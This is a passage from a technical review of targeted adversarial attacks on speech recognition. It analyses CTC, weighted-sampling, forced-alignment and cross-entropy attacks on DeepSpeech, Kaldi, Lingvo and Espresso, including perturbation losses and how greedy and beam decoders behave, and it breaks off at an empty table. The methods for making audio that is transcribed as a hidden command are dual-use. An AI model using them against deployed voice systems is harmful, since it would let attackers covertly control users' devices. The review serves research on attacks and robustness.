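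They attribute the plateau to the non-linear feature extraction and the long chain of recurrent steps, and present it as preliminary evidence that audio differs from images. However, the comparison favours the iterative line, because they already knew that it ended at a solution. The comparison shows that the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to a distant target, but not that it is a better guide for images.

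Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried to make five image classifiers assign chosen labels to 100 photographs. With 100 iterations of Adam, every attack worked on the classifier it was designed for. With a single gradient step, most attacks failed, whatever the size of the step. They then varied one photograph along the gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. Within that plane, no classifier output more than 21 of its 1,000 labels, so most target labels could not be reached there.

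One step can be enough for an untargeted attack. It left the five classifiers with only 1% to 5% of their answers correct, and Carlini and Wagner could also cause untargeted errors in speech with one step. The plateau therefore reflects the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks more than the difference between speech and images.

Sequences may add a difficulty, because the optimization also has to settle on an alignment. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on rows of handwritten digits, the alignment near the changed digit usually settled within 100 steps, and the remaining steps mostly shrank the perturbation.

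The targeted trials in *Houdini* were also iterative, so single-step attacks can't explain the 2017 results, but the number of iterations might. Cisse and colleagues stopped their vision attacks there after at most 300 iterations. If the speech trials stopped at a similar point, they may have ended too early. Yuan and colleagues needed an average of 199 steps to change the label of an ordinary photograph, but between 1,443 and 4,098 to change a word, with three rounds of search for the constant in each case.

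Much of that extra work came from the search. With the balance between the two terms adjusted automatically during the descent, attacks averaged 253 steps for photographs and 480 to 682 for words. The networks and losses also differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much work a sequence adds. They suggest that attacking sequences takes more steps but is still feasible.

### Every character at once

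Matching a target transcript exactly is hard because every character must be right. If each character were right with probability $p$, independently of the others, an attack on a target of $n$ characters would succeed with probability $p^n$. For 40 characters, that is 67% when $p$ is 0.99, 13% when it is 0.95, and 1.5% when it is 0.90.

An attacker who can follow the gradient doesn't face these odds, because gradient descent can keep correcting whichever characters are still wrong. Longer targets do require a louder perturbation. Carlini and Wagner report an increase of about 0.1 dB per extra character, which raises the perturbation's peak by 1.2%. At that rate, 60 extra characters double the peak.

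The effect of target length on distortion is easy to miss in a small experiment. *FAAG* (2022), which speeds up the attack by using only part of the recording, found that target length determined neither the success rate nor the distortion on 100 clips. One of its target phrases, "call john smith and david", has 25 characters. At 0.1 dB per extra character, it should need only 2 dB more distortion than a five-character phrase, while distortion in Carlini and Wagner's experiment varied by about 30 dB between attacks.

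*Dompteur* (2021) covered a wider range, with targets of 1 to 20 phones (single speech sounds) per second of audio and 20 attacks at each rate. The perturbation grew louder relative to the recording up to about 12 phones per second and then levelled off.

The odds of getting each part of the target right do multiply when the attacker can't correct mistakes. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) trained five copies of a small recognizer of spoken digits. Perturbations that worked on one copy produced the target digit 42% of the time when tried on the others. With four digits per recording, the rate dropped to 4%, close to the 3% expected if each digit succeeded independently.

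A perturbation that has to work on every recording can't be adjusted to suit each one. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) optimized a four-second sound to make a recognizer with an attention decoder output the same text for any recording that follows it. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, it succeeded 99.9% of the time with "thank you", 67% with "to be or not to be", and 1.6% when the target continued with "that is the question". If each word failed independently at the same rate, the ten-word version would have succeeded about 51% of the time, so something else also lowered its success rate, perhaps the four-second limit. Word frequency seemed to matter as well. "Carpe diem" is only one character longer than "thank you", but it succeeded less often, even with a perturbation about 12 dB louder.

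*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* attributes the difficulty of attacking speech to the number of possible outputs. Its attack estimates gradients instead of computing them, and it made DeepSpeech output the exact two-word target for 35% of clips. The paper considers this low rate natural because a recognizer has millions of possible outputs, while an image classifier has at most a few hundred. But Carlini and Wagner had always succeeded on the same set of clips and the same recognizer, with just as many possible outputs. The difference was that their attack had access to the gradient.

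Its other headline figure, an 89% similarity between output and target, overstates how close the attacks came to their targets, because the formula divides the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcript. With a 50-character original and a ten-character target, an empty output would score 80%.

### Sounds to create and sounds to suppress

Carlini and Wagner found longer recordings easier to attack, which they attribute to the attacker being able to keep sounds already in the recording instead of creating them. They think this advantage roughly cancels the added difficulty of a longer target transcription, but they couldn't establish this with statistical significance.

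Their other results fit the idea that creating sounds is the part of an attack that requires the loudest perturbations. Silencing speech took much quieter perturbations than replacing one sentence with another, and making music transcribe as speech took louder ones. Music has no words for the attacker to reuse. But it is also unlike anything in the recognizer's training data, which could make it harder to attack for other reasons.

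A longer recording also has more frames per target character, which gives the attacker more possible alignments and more time for each sound. This alone might explain the advantage. *Dompteur* measured only the ratio of target length to recording length, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Suppressing sounds is easy only where the perturbation can reach them. Lu and colleagues also overlaid their four-second perturbation on the start of each recording and tested three recognizers with the same features, training data and encoder, the part of the network that processes the audio. The target was "thank you". The attention decoder output it for 99% of clean recordings and the CTC recognizer for none. The attention decoder attended only to the beginning, output the target and stopped, while the CTC recognizer kept transcribing the untouched speech after the perturbation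 ended. This shows how much the difficulty depends on the output layer, but it can't explain why one of the 2017 and 2018 attacks failed and the other worked, because both targeted CTC recognizers.

If creating sounds takes a lot of distortion, a target that sounds like the original should need less distortion than one that doesn't. *Houdini* provides the main evidence for this, in two transcripts and a brief description. Carlini and Wagner chose targets at random and did not report distortion by phonetic distance. Markert and colleagues made attacks that changed a single vowel, diphthong or consonant, but made only seven of each kind per language.

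*Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* does not settle whether longer targets are harder to reach. It ran the CTC attack on DeepSpeech with 16 targets, from "yes" to long sentences full of rare letters, and one clip from each of 109 speakers. Its results include all 109 speakers for short commands, 81 for a sentence of about 110 characters, and 47 for another of about 120. The paper does not explain the missing speakers. If their attacks failed, the success rate for the longer sentence was 43%. But some clips may have been too short, because at 50 frames a second that sentence has no possible alignment in a clip of less than about 2.5 seconds.

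Clip length can't explain every gap. "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" has results for all 109 speakers, but the shorter "pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs" has them for only 95. The paper reports that targets rich in hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh" were especially unstable, but it was measuring whether a speaker-recognition system still recognized the voice, not how hard the attack was. It also groups results only by target and doesn't compare each target's sounds with those of the original clip, so it doesn't measure the effect of phonetic distance.

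### Feature extraction and recurrent layers

Feature extraction is unlikely to explain the failure in 2017. Cisse and colleagues probably changed the spectrogram directly, which avoids most of the extraction. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* describes what is evidently the same attack as producing altered spectrograms but not altered audio. By contrast, the attack that succeeded in 2018 had to go through the whole extraction.

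Backpropagating through the audio features had still been a practical obstacle. In January 2018, the same month as Carlini and Wagner's paper, *Did you hear that?* by Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava presented a gradient-free attack on a classifier of single spoken words. It described this backpropagation as a hurdle for white-box attacks and left attacks on whole sentences as an open question.

Some evidence suggests that recurrent layers dampen perturbations. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) measured how much an altered recording changed each layer of a DeepSpeech 2 model. The change was largest in the upper convolutional layers and shrank at the first recurrent layer, plausibly because the surrounding sounds help correct a disturbed frame. But this was a black-box attack, and a perturbation optimized through the recurrent layers could be built to survive them.

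Abdullah and colleagues changed their digit recognizer one part at a time, retrained it, and again measured how often a perturbation made for one copy produced its target output on another.

| Change to the digit recognizer | Targeted attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of fixed feature extraction | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
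| One label per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |

The sequence output had the largest effect, followed by recurrence and then feature extraction. Audio was not harder than images in this pipeline, but the comparison was unfair to images because the experiment flattened each one into a single row of pixels and processed it like sound. The table also measures transfer rather than white-box difficulty, because Abdullah and colleagues kept only perturbations that already fooled their own recognizer with a confidence above 0.99. The table therefore shows which parts make an attack specific to one network, which may not be the parts that made the 2017 attack fail.

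Poor transfer between models is sometimes cited as a difference between speech and images, but it also occurs with images and does not hold for every speech recognizer. *SoK* (2020), a survey by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, found that attacks on speech systems almost never transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues had already found similarly poor transfer for targeted attacks on large image classifiers. A perturbation made for one classifier produced its target label on another at most 4% of the time, and the rate rose substantially only when they optimized against several classifiers at once. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports targeted transfer rates of up to 80%, at an SNR of 30 dB, between speech recognizers that first learn from unlabelled speech, and its ablation identifies that form of training as the main cause.

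## Weighting the parts of the transcript that are still wrong, 2019 to 2021

In *Towards Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and Ding (2019) kept the CTC loss and strengthened the perturbation wherever the transcript was still wrong, to avoid the drawbacks of the 2018 hinge attack. The later version, *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, reports attacks on DeepSpeech that were quieter than Carlini and Wagner's and took about four minutes each, though the weighting probably explains little of that speed.

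### The last letters take the longest

Liu and colleagues measured how long the attack takes to correct the last three wrong characters. The first took 7.52% of the generation time, the second 15.43%, and the third 32.16%. Each took about twice as long as the one before, and together they took more than half the time.

The black-box attack in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* also slows down near the end. It reached the exact target for 22% of clips within 1,000 rounds, but 2,000 more rounds raised this to only 35%. Most failures ended only a few edits from the target.

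One possible explanation is that the CTC gradient keeps acting on frames that are already correct. Markert and colleagues also noticed this, and tried to reduce the work by choosing targets that differ from the original in a single speech sound. Suppose a target has only one possible alignment to 100 frames, and the desired symbol has probability 0.95 in the correct frames and 0.30 in the wrong ones.

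| Wrong frames left | Total push on wrong frames | Total push on correct frames | Share spent on wrong frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.00 | 4.50 | 61% |
| 3 | 2.10 | 4.85 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 4.95 | 12% |

Yet each wrong frame gets the same push, 0.70, in every row. If each frame depended only on its own samples, the last letter would change as quickly as the first. The correct frames slow the last letter only where they compete with it for the same samples or for the limited loudness allowed.

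Some slowing would occur with any loss, because the attack works on all the characters at once and the hardest ones finish last. Suppose 40 characters are wrong and each has the same small chance of being corrected at every step, independently of the others. If the average time to correct one character is 1, the expected waits for the last three corrections are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, out of a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40, or about 4.28. These waits take up 7.8%, 11.7% and 23.4% of the total time, even though no effort is wasted on correct characters. The measured shares rise more steeply, so the CTC loss may well add to the delay, but timing the same corrections with a hinge loss would be a better test.

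### From a wrong letter to a stretch of sound

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the recognizer outputs "warld" when the target is "world". The attack compares the two texts to locate the wrong letter, "a", then uses the current alignment to identify the frames that produced it and the stretch of the waveform they cover. DeepSpeech starts a frame every 320 samples and each frame covers 512, so if the "a" came from frames 30 and 31, counting from zero, the stretch runs from sample 9,600 to sample 10,431. The attack multiplies the perturbation there by a weight $\omega$, which is 1.2 in the later version.

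Written as an objective, the attack minimizes

$$\ell(x + \alpha \odot \delta,\; t), \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if sample } j \text{ lies in a located stretch} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the CTC loss and $\odot$ multiplies sample by sample. The preprint prints a different formula, which adds up a separate CTC loss for each located position. A single sample has no CTC loss, so the version above is probably closer to what the attack does.

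The weight immediately makes the existing perturbation in that stretch 20% larger, or 1.6 dB louder. It also makes later steps larger. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\delta_j$ contains a factor $\alpha_j$, and the audio changes by $\alpha_j$ times the change in $\delta_j$. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the audio 1.44 times as far. Adam largely cancels constant factors in the gradient, so it moves the audio about 1.2 times as far.

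Carlini and Wagner's weights $c_i$ multiply the hinge loss at each frame. Here the weight multiplies samples of the audio, which makes the targeting less precise because each sample affects at least 19 frames. The CTC loss also still applies to every frame, including the correct ones. However, the attacker does not need a finished attack to start from and can read a new alignment from the network at any step, so letters can still move to other frames.

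The procedure works better for wrong letters than for missing ones. If the recognizer outputs "opn" for "open", the current alignment contains no "e" to look up, so the attacker has to choose a stretch of audio somewhere between the "p" and the "n".

### Fourteen times faster than what?

The later version compares its results with figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| | Liu and colleagues | Figures for Carlini and Wagner |
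|---|---|---|
| Time per attack | 251 seconds | about 3,600 seconds |
| Perturbation's peak below the recording's | 46.92 dB | 38 dB |
| Samples perturbed | 75% | all |

The figures in the last column appear to come from Carlini and Wagner's paper, not from a new run on the same clips and targets. They also seem to combine results from two attacks. The one-hour time is for the CTC attack, which averaged only 31 dB, while the 38 dB is for the slower hinge attack. Liu and colleagues did run Carlini and Wagner's code in the preprint, but to test robustness to noise.

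Most of the difference in time comes from the number of steps, since Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000 and the weighted attack used 500. If both used their full allowance, each step took 0.72 seconds for Carlini and Wagner and 0.50 seconds for the weighted attack, on the same model of graphics card. Carlini and Wagner also kept lowering the cap on the perturbation after the first success, so their hour includes time spent after the attack had reached the target. A fairer comparison would record the step at which an attack first worked separately from the step that gave its best result, as Markert and colleagues did. When Carlini and Wagner ran ten attacks at once, each took only a few minutes.

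The choice of targets may also matter. The preprint used three short commands instead of random transcripts. Its perturbations grew louder as the commands grew longer, from 41.8 dB below the recording for "hello world" to 35.8 dB below it for "okay google restart phone now".

### What each component contributed

None of the ablations isolates the weighting, but the timings give a rough upper bound on how much it can help. In the preprint, the weighting begins only when the transcript is one edit from the target. If the last correction takes 32.16% of the time, making it instantaneous would speed up the attack by a factor of 1.5. Making the last three corrections instantaneous would speed it up by a factor of 2.2, still far below a factor of 14.

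The other component, sampling, perturbs only a random selection of samples. Liu and colleagues argue that this reduces the computation and makes the result more robust. Their derivation splits the frames into those that stay fixed and those that change, but randomly chosen samples are scattered over the whole recording. Even when the attack perturbs only 5% of the samples, a 512-sample window contains about 26 changed ones, so almost no frame stays fixed. The network still has to process the full recording at every step.

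The preprint tested three sampling rates. These are the results with its best penalty on the size of the perturbation:

| Samples perturbed | Success rate | Perturbation's peak below the recording's | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 27.4 dB | 293 seconds |
| 15% | 100% | 36.0 dB | 257 seconds |
| 30% | 100% | 42.5 dB | 273 seconds |

Perturbing fewer samples made the attack louder and less reliable, but not faster. The later version's choice of 75% fits that trend. Sampling may still make the attack more robust to noise. When Liu and colleagues added random values of up to 25 to each sample, none of Carlini and Wagner's perturbed recordings produced the target, while those made with sampling were nearly as robust as unaltered speech.

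The choice of penalty made little difference. The preprint compared four penalties, based on the distance between the waveforms, their cosine similarity, the distance between their spectrograms, and the perturbation's peak level. With 30% of samples perturbed, attacks using each penalty succeeded on at least 99% of clips, and their average distortions were within 3 dB of each other. Cosine similarity gave the lowest average distortion, 0.4 dB below that of waveform distance.

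Shrinking the step size after a success is a more plausible reason for the quiet results. For a recording with a peak of 20,000, a perturbation 46.92 dB lower has a peak of about 90. Carlini and Wagner's learning rate moves a sample by roughly 10 in one step, a ninth of that peak, which is too much to settle close to the boundary between success and failure.

Perturbing one continuous stretch saves more computation than scattering the changes, because the attacker can run the network on that stretch alone. *FAAG* perturbs only the beginning of the recording. It uses the number of frames per character in the original transcript to estimate how much audio the target needs. If a five-second clip has 250 frames and 50 characters, a 20-character target gets 100 frames, or two seconds. The attack optimizes the perturbation on those frames, then reattaches the rest of the recording. This cut generation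 time by about 60% compared with its baseline, and the average success rate was above 85%. But *FAAG* counts an attack as successful if the target appears anywhere in the transcript, which is easier than matching the whole text.

### The claim about beam search

Liu and colleagues say their method works against both greedy decoding and beam search because the weight applies to a continuous stretch of audio rather than a single character. Their later experiments used a beam-search decoder, and the attack worked. In one respect, this makes their result more impressive relative to the 38 dB figure, which came from an attack that only had to work against greedy decoding.

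Their explanation is less convincing. Carlini and Wagner's basic CTC attack was not restricted to greedy decoding either. If anything, beam search makes the wrong letters harder to locate, because a wrong letter in its transcript may not appear in the frame-by-frame alignment at all. Mislocating a letter does little harm, though, because the weight is small and the loss still covers the whole recording.

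### Fixing the alignment in advance

Attackers can also use a forced aligner to choose an alignment before gradient descent begins. This is common in attacks on hybrid recognizers, such as those built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi. A hybrid recognizer's network assigns each frame a probability for every state, where a state represents part of a speech sound. Viterbi decoding then searches for the best sequence of states that the dictionary and language model allow.

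Forced alignment is the same search with the text already decided. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the states that spell the target, and $V_i(j)$ the best log-probability of reaching state $s_j$ at frame $i$. Leaving out the probabilities of moving between states,

$$V_i(j) = \ln p_i(s_j) + \max\big[V_{i-1}(j),\; V_{i-1}(j-1)\big].$$

Tracing the best path backwards gives one state $a_i$ for each frame. The attacker then minimizes the cross-entropy summed over all frames, $-\sum_i \ln p_i(a_i)$. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) use this alignment and loss to attack Kaldi through a loudspeaker, adding simulated room echoes during gradient descent.

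Suppose the target has two states, A and B, and the recording has four frames. Across the frames, the probabilities of A are 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of B are 0.01, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. Forced alignment chooses A B B B, with a loss of 5.6. Dividing the frames equally gives A A B B, with a loss of 7.9, because the attack would have to make the network recognize A in the second frame, where B is already more probable.

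This means the attacker doesn't need to run a CTC attack first to get an alignment, but cross-entropy still produces gradients for frames that are already right. The labels also don't have to come from the recognizer under attack. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, took them from a separate program, the Montreal forced aligner, to attack a recognizer of spoken digits. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, used the same method on a similar recognizer. With targets of one to five random digits, the output had a WER of 10.46% against the target at their largest perturbation size, so the attack controlled the output well but not perfectly on a vocabulary of ten digits.

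The decoder can still override the labels. Däubener and colleagues also attacked recognizers whose networks contain randomness, and found that averaging the gradient over several random versions of the network weakened the attack. With averaging, the output returned to the original text more often, which they attribute to the way Viterbi decoding favors sequences that are consistent over time.

The attack on Kaldi in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* shows the drawbacks of a poor alignment. The table gives audible noise as the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold of hearing. All four results are after 500 steps.

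| Limit on the perturbation | Alignment | WER against the target | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal division | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| None | Forced | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| Up to 20 dB over the hearing threshold | Equal division | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Up to 20 dB over the hearing threshold | Forced | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

Without a limit on the perturbation's loudness, even a crude alignment works, because the attack can create each sound wherever the alignment puts it. With a limit, equal division nearly doubles the error rate and also adds more noise.

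Even the best alignment is imperfect, because the aligner has to fit the target to a recording in which nobody says it. Sometimes the aligner finds no fit, and the Kaldi attack then uses equal division instead. The attack worked best with targets of about four speech sounds per second or fewer, and the error rate rose as the targets became denser.

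## Cross-entropy attacks on attention decoders, from 2019

The hinge attack, the weighted attack and the attacks with forced alignment all require choosing which frame should produce which part of the target. An attention decoder has no output for each frame, so an attacker can skip this step. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked such a recognizer with its ordinary training loss, the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the text. The recognizer transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as the target sentences. A low value of this loss also guarantees more about the decoder's output than a low CTC loss does.

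### One term for each token

An attention decoder's probability for a text is a product with one factor for each token, where a token is a character or a piece of a word. Write the target as $t_1, \dots, t_U$ and let $t_{U+1}$ be the end-of-sentence token, or end token for short. The attack loss is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\ell(x', t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{U+1} \ln P(t_i \mid x', t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

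To compute each term, the attacker gives the decoder the target's earlier tokens as context, regardless of which tokens the decoder would have output. This is called teacher forcing, and Chan and colleagues used it in training with the true transcript in place of the target.

Suppose a recognizer outputs "call mom now", the attacker wants "call tom", and each word is one token. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes up the desired token's logit. This strength equals 1 minus the token's current probability.

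| Desired token | Context supplied | Probability | Term in the loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call | none | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| tom | call | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| end of text | call tom | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The three terms add up to a loss of 4.02. Like the CTC loss, this loss still slightly favors raising the probability of a token that is already right, here "call". If the decoder had been fed its own outputs, it would have written "call mom" and never reached the context in the last row. Teacher forcing lets the attacker optimize the end of the target before the middle is right.

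Without the last term, the attack could bring the loss close to zero by making "call" and "tom" nearly certain, and the decoder would still output "call tom now". Attention decoders don't always stop where they should, even without an attack. *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances* (2020) describes many five-second recordings for which such a model output more than 500 characters.

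If the target is the empty text, the loss has only one term, for the end token. The attacker then has to change only one decision, whereas silencing a CTC recognizer requires a blank or a space in every frame. Lu and colleagues tried this target with their four-second perturbation, which has to work on any recording. Laid over the start of clean LibriSpeech clips, it silenced the attention decoder 99% of the time and the CTC recognizer 3% of the time. For the attention decoder, it was also about 7 dB quieter than the perturbation for "thank you".

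The attacker doesn't have to choose an alignment in advance because a sequence of tokens contains no blanks or repeats to place. The decoder's attention weights determine which part of the audio influences each token. These weights are a differentiable function of the audio, so gradient descent can move a word to another part of the recording while it changes the sound. Chan and colleagues found that after training the weights usually concentrate on a few frames, so they resemble an alignment.

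When the tokens are pieces of words, a decoder might be able to write "hello" as either "hel" and "lo" or "hell" and "o". The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all such splits, but the attacker normally uses only the split that the recognizer's own tokenizer produces. The loss therefore slightly understates the target's probability, which is harmless.

### When the decoder has to return the target

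Greedy decoding returns the target if every target token, including the end token, is the most probable one given the target tokens before it. At the first step there are no earlier tokens, so greedy decoding uses the same distribution as the teacher-forced loss and picks $t_1$. If it has output $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$ so far, its context is the same as under teacher forcing, so it picks $t_i$. At step $U+1$ it picks the end token and stops.

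Conversely, ties aside, if greedy decoding returns this sequence of tokens, each token must have been the top choice at its step. A hinge loss on each decoder step would therefore be zero exactly when greedy decoding returns the target tokens. With CTC, a zero hinge loss on the frames guarantees the target text, but the loss can also be above zero when greedy decoding returns that text through a different alignment. Lu and colleagues mention that losses tailored to one architecture are possible, but they kept each recognizer's training loss so that one method would work for all three.

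A summed cross-entropy loss below ln 2, or about 0.693, guarantees that both greedy decoding and beam search return the target. At that loss, the target's probability is above one half. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each of them must also be above one half. Each target token is therefore the most probable at its step, and greedy decoding picks it.

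In beam search, the probability of the target's first $i$ tokens is the product of the first $i$ factors. This product is at least the probability of the whole target, so it is more than one half. All the other candidates at step $i$, finished or unfinished, share the remaining probability. The target's beginning therefore ranks first at every step, and beam search can't discard it. The complete target also has more than half of the probability, so no other text can rank above it. This argument relies on a property that Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, call monotonicity, which means that adding a token to a text can never raise its log-probability. The proof applies to what they describe as standard beam search, in which finished texts stay in the beam and are ranked against unfinished ones.

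Between the two conditions, the two decoders can produce different outputs. In the next table, the target is "no", the only competing word at the first step is "yes", and the beam keeps two candidates. In each pair of numbers, the first is the probability of the word and the second is the probability of the end token after it.

| Target "no" | Rival "yes" | Loss | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
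| 0.51, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.99 | 1.35 | no | yes |
| 0.45, 0.99 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.81 | yes | no |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.99 | 0.58 | no | no |

In the first row, both target tokens are top choices, so greedy decoding returns "no". But the decoder splits its probability between ending the text there and continuing it, perhaps as "no one", so the complete text "no" has a probability of only 0.26. The rival has a probability of 0.49 × 0.99, or 0.485, and wins in beam search. The second row has a lower loss, yet greedy decoding fails because it picks a wrong first token and then continues a text that the loss does not measure. It therefore makes sense for an attack to put more emphasis on the first token, as a later attack on Whisper does.

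The condition on the summed loss is hard to meet for long targets. A target of 40 tokens meets it only if the 41 probabilities average about 0.983. If each were 0.6, every token would still be the top choice, so greedy decoding would return the target despite a summed loss of 20.9. Some recognizers may rarely assign probabilities as high as 0.983. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (Chorowski and Jaitly, 2016) trained its recognizers with label smoothing, which sets the desired probability of the correct token at 0.90 or 0.95 instead of 1. At 0.95 per token, the probability of a text falls below one half after 13 tokens, even if the audio matches it perfectly. An attack can push the network to probabilities above those it was trained to give, but this is usually unnecessary.

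Unlike with an attention decoder, a CTC loss below ln 2 does not guarantee that greedy decoding outputs the target, and in the two-frame recording it did not. This is because CTC spreads a text's probability over many alignments, none of which has to be likely, while an attention decoder can produce a given sequence of tokens in only one way.

### Decoders outside the guarantee

Many recognizers don't rank texts by probability alone. Chan and colleagues noticed that their network slightly favoured short texts, so they ranked the finished candidates by

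$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{\text{number of characters in } y} + \lambda \log P_{\text{lm}}(y),$$

where the last term comes from a separate language model and $\lambda$ is its weight. Leave out the language model for the moment and suppose that the target is "no", with a probability of 0.6. Its score is ln 0.6 divided by 2, or −0.26. A rival of 20 characters with a probability of only 0.05 scores −0.15 and wins.

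A stricter loss threshold fixes this. If the target's loss is $\ell$, the rival's probability is at most $1 - e^{-\ell}$. The target ranks first again when its loss is below 0.28, provided that no candidate has more than five times as many characters as the target and that the division by length affects only the final ranking, not the search.

Adding a language model can do more damage. In an example from Chorowski and Jaitly, the language model gave the correct 15-word transcript a log-probability of −108.5 and the empty text −3.5. With their typical language model weight of 0.5, this gives the empty text an advantage of 52.5. Their recognizer gave the empty text a log-probability of −12.5. If an attack raised the recognizer's probability for a target of this length to one half and left its probability for the empty text unchanged, the combined scores would be about −55 for the target and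 −14 for the empty text. A beam search wide enough to keep the empty text would then return it. Chorowski and Jaitly saw such truncated outputs mainly with wide beams, and they prevented them by rewarding texts whose attention covers more of the recording.

One version of beam search can stop too early. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, found that two widely used libraries, fairseq and Hugging Face's Transformers, set finished texts aside and end the search once the number of finished texts equals the beam width. Suppose the beam width is two and the target has ten tokens. Each target token, and finally the end token, has a probability of 0.95, so the loss is 0.56 and the guarantee should apply. But suppose the end token comes second at the first two steps, with a probability of 0.03. The search sets aside the empty text at step one (0.03) and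 a one-token text at step two (0.0285). With two finished texts, it stops and returns the empty one.

The end token only has to outrank most of the other alternatives at enough steps, which it can do with a probability far below 0.03 when the decoder is confident. With a beam width of one, this version is the same as greedy decoding and the guarantee holds.

An attacker can deal with all three exceptions by running the real decoder and checking the transcript, which practical attacks do anyway. The exceptions matter more to someone who takes a low loss to mean that the attack succeeded.

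### A thousand sentences on Lingvo

Qin and colleagues used a two-stage attack on a recognizer from Lingvo, Google's toolkit for sequence models. The recognizer, whose design follows that of Chan and colleagues, encodes the audio with convolutional and recurrent layers and outputs the text with a recurrent attention decoder.

The first stage minimizes only the cross-entropy and caps the perturbation's peak. The cap starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, about 6% of the largest possible value. After each success, the attack lowers the cap by the same rule as the later version of Carlini and Wagner's code. This stage takes 1,000 steps, each changing a sample by roughly 100.

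The second stage removes the cap and, like Szurley and Kolter's attack, adds a penalty based on masking. The penalty grows with how far the perturbation exceeds the level that the original sound can hide. It replaces the earlier measures of the perturbation's size and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Its weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.05. The attack multiplies $\alpha$ by 1.2 every 20 steps if the output matches the target, and by 0.8 every 50 steps if it doesn't. This stage takes 4,000 steps, with a step size of 1 that later falls to 0.1.

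Raising $\alpha$ after every success partly acts like a hinge. Cross-entropy still has a slope after a success, but that slope counts for less relative to the penalty as $\alpha$ grows, until the output changes and $\alpha$ falls again.

Qin and colleagues drew 1,000 clips and 1,000 separate target sentences from the clean LibriSpeech test set. After the attack altered the clips, the recognizer output every target exactly. On the unaltered clips, it got only 58.6% of the sentences completely right, with a word error rate (WER) of 4.47%. The attack's success rate is higher because it adjusts each recording for thousands of steps and checks the output along the way, while a speaker reads the sentence once.

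They gave each clip a target of about the same length as its original transcript, since they considered it unrealistic to turn a clip of ten words into a text of twenty. The lengths matched fairly loosely. In one printed pair, the original has 24 words and the target, which begins "old will is a fine fellow but poor and helpless", has 16. The perfect score therefore doesn't cover targets much longer than the original, which would probably need louder perturbations.

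The loudness of these attacks is also hard to compare with that of the attacks on DeepSpeech, because Qin and colleagues report listening tests instead of decibels. Listeners called an altered clip identical to the original 76% of the time, compared with 85% for a clip paired with itself and 24% for clips altered with Carlini and Wagner's method. Carlini and Wagner's method also reached the target on all 100 clips in the comparison, so the second stage improved the sound but not the success rate.

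To make recordings that still work when played in an echoing room, Qin and colleagues averaged the same cross-entropy over randomly simulated rooms. In simulated rooms that the attack had not used, up to 65% of the outputs matched the target exactly, compared with none for perturbations made without the simulation.

### The same loss on other decoders

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, ran the two-stage attack on Espresso, a recognizer whose encoder and decoder are Transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers. On 100 LibriSpeech clips, the output had a WER of 4.0% against the target. When they instead minimized the cross-entropy of a target sentence in one step or seven, the WER against the target stayed close to 100%. This was true even when they allowed changes of up to 0.2, apparently on a scale where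 the loudest possible sample is 1. The loss was suitable in all three cases, but only the long optimization reached the target.

The long attack on Espresso may also have needed larger perturbations. Their cap started at 0.75, about 12 times the cap on Lingvo if both used the same scale. Żelasko and colleagues mention the high magnitude of these perturbations in explaining why some of them also disrupted DeepSpeech.

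*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* offers a fairly clean comparison of how hard attention decoders and CTC output layers are to attack. It used two recognizers, an LSTM and a Transformer, each trained with both CTC and cross-entropy losses. It attacked the attention decoder with cross-entropy, then removed the decoder and attacked the encoder as a CTC recognizer. Each attack took 5,000 steps on 100 clips and targeted whichever of three fixed sentences was closest in length to the original.

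| Recognizer | Attacked output | Exact matches | Signal-to-noise ratio |
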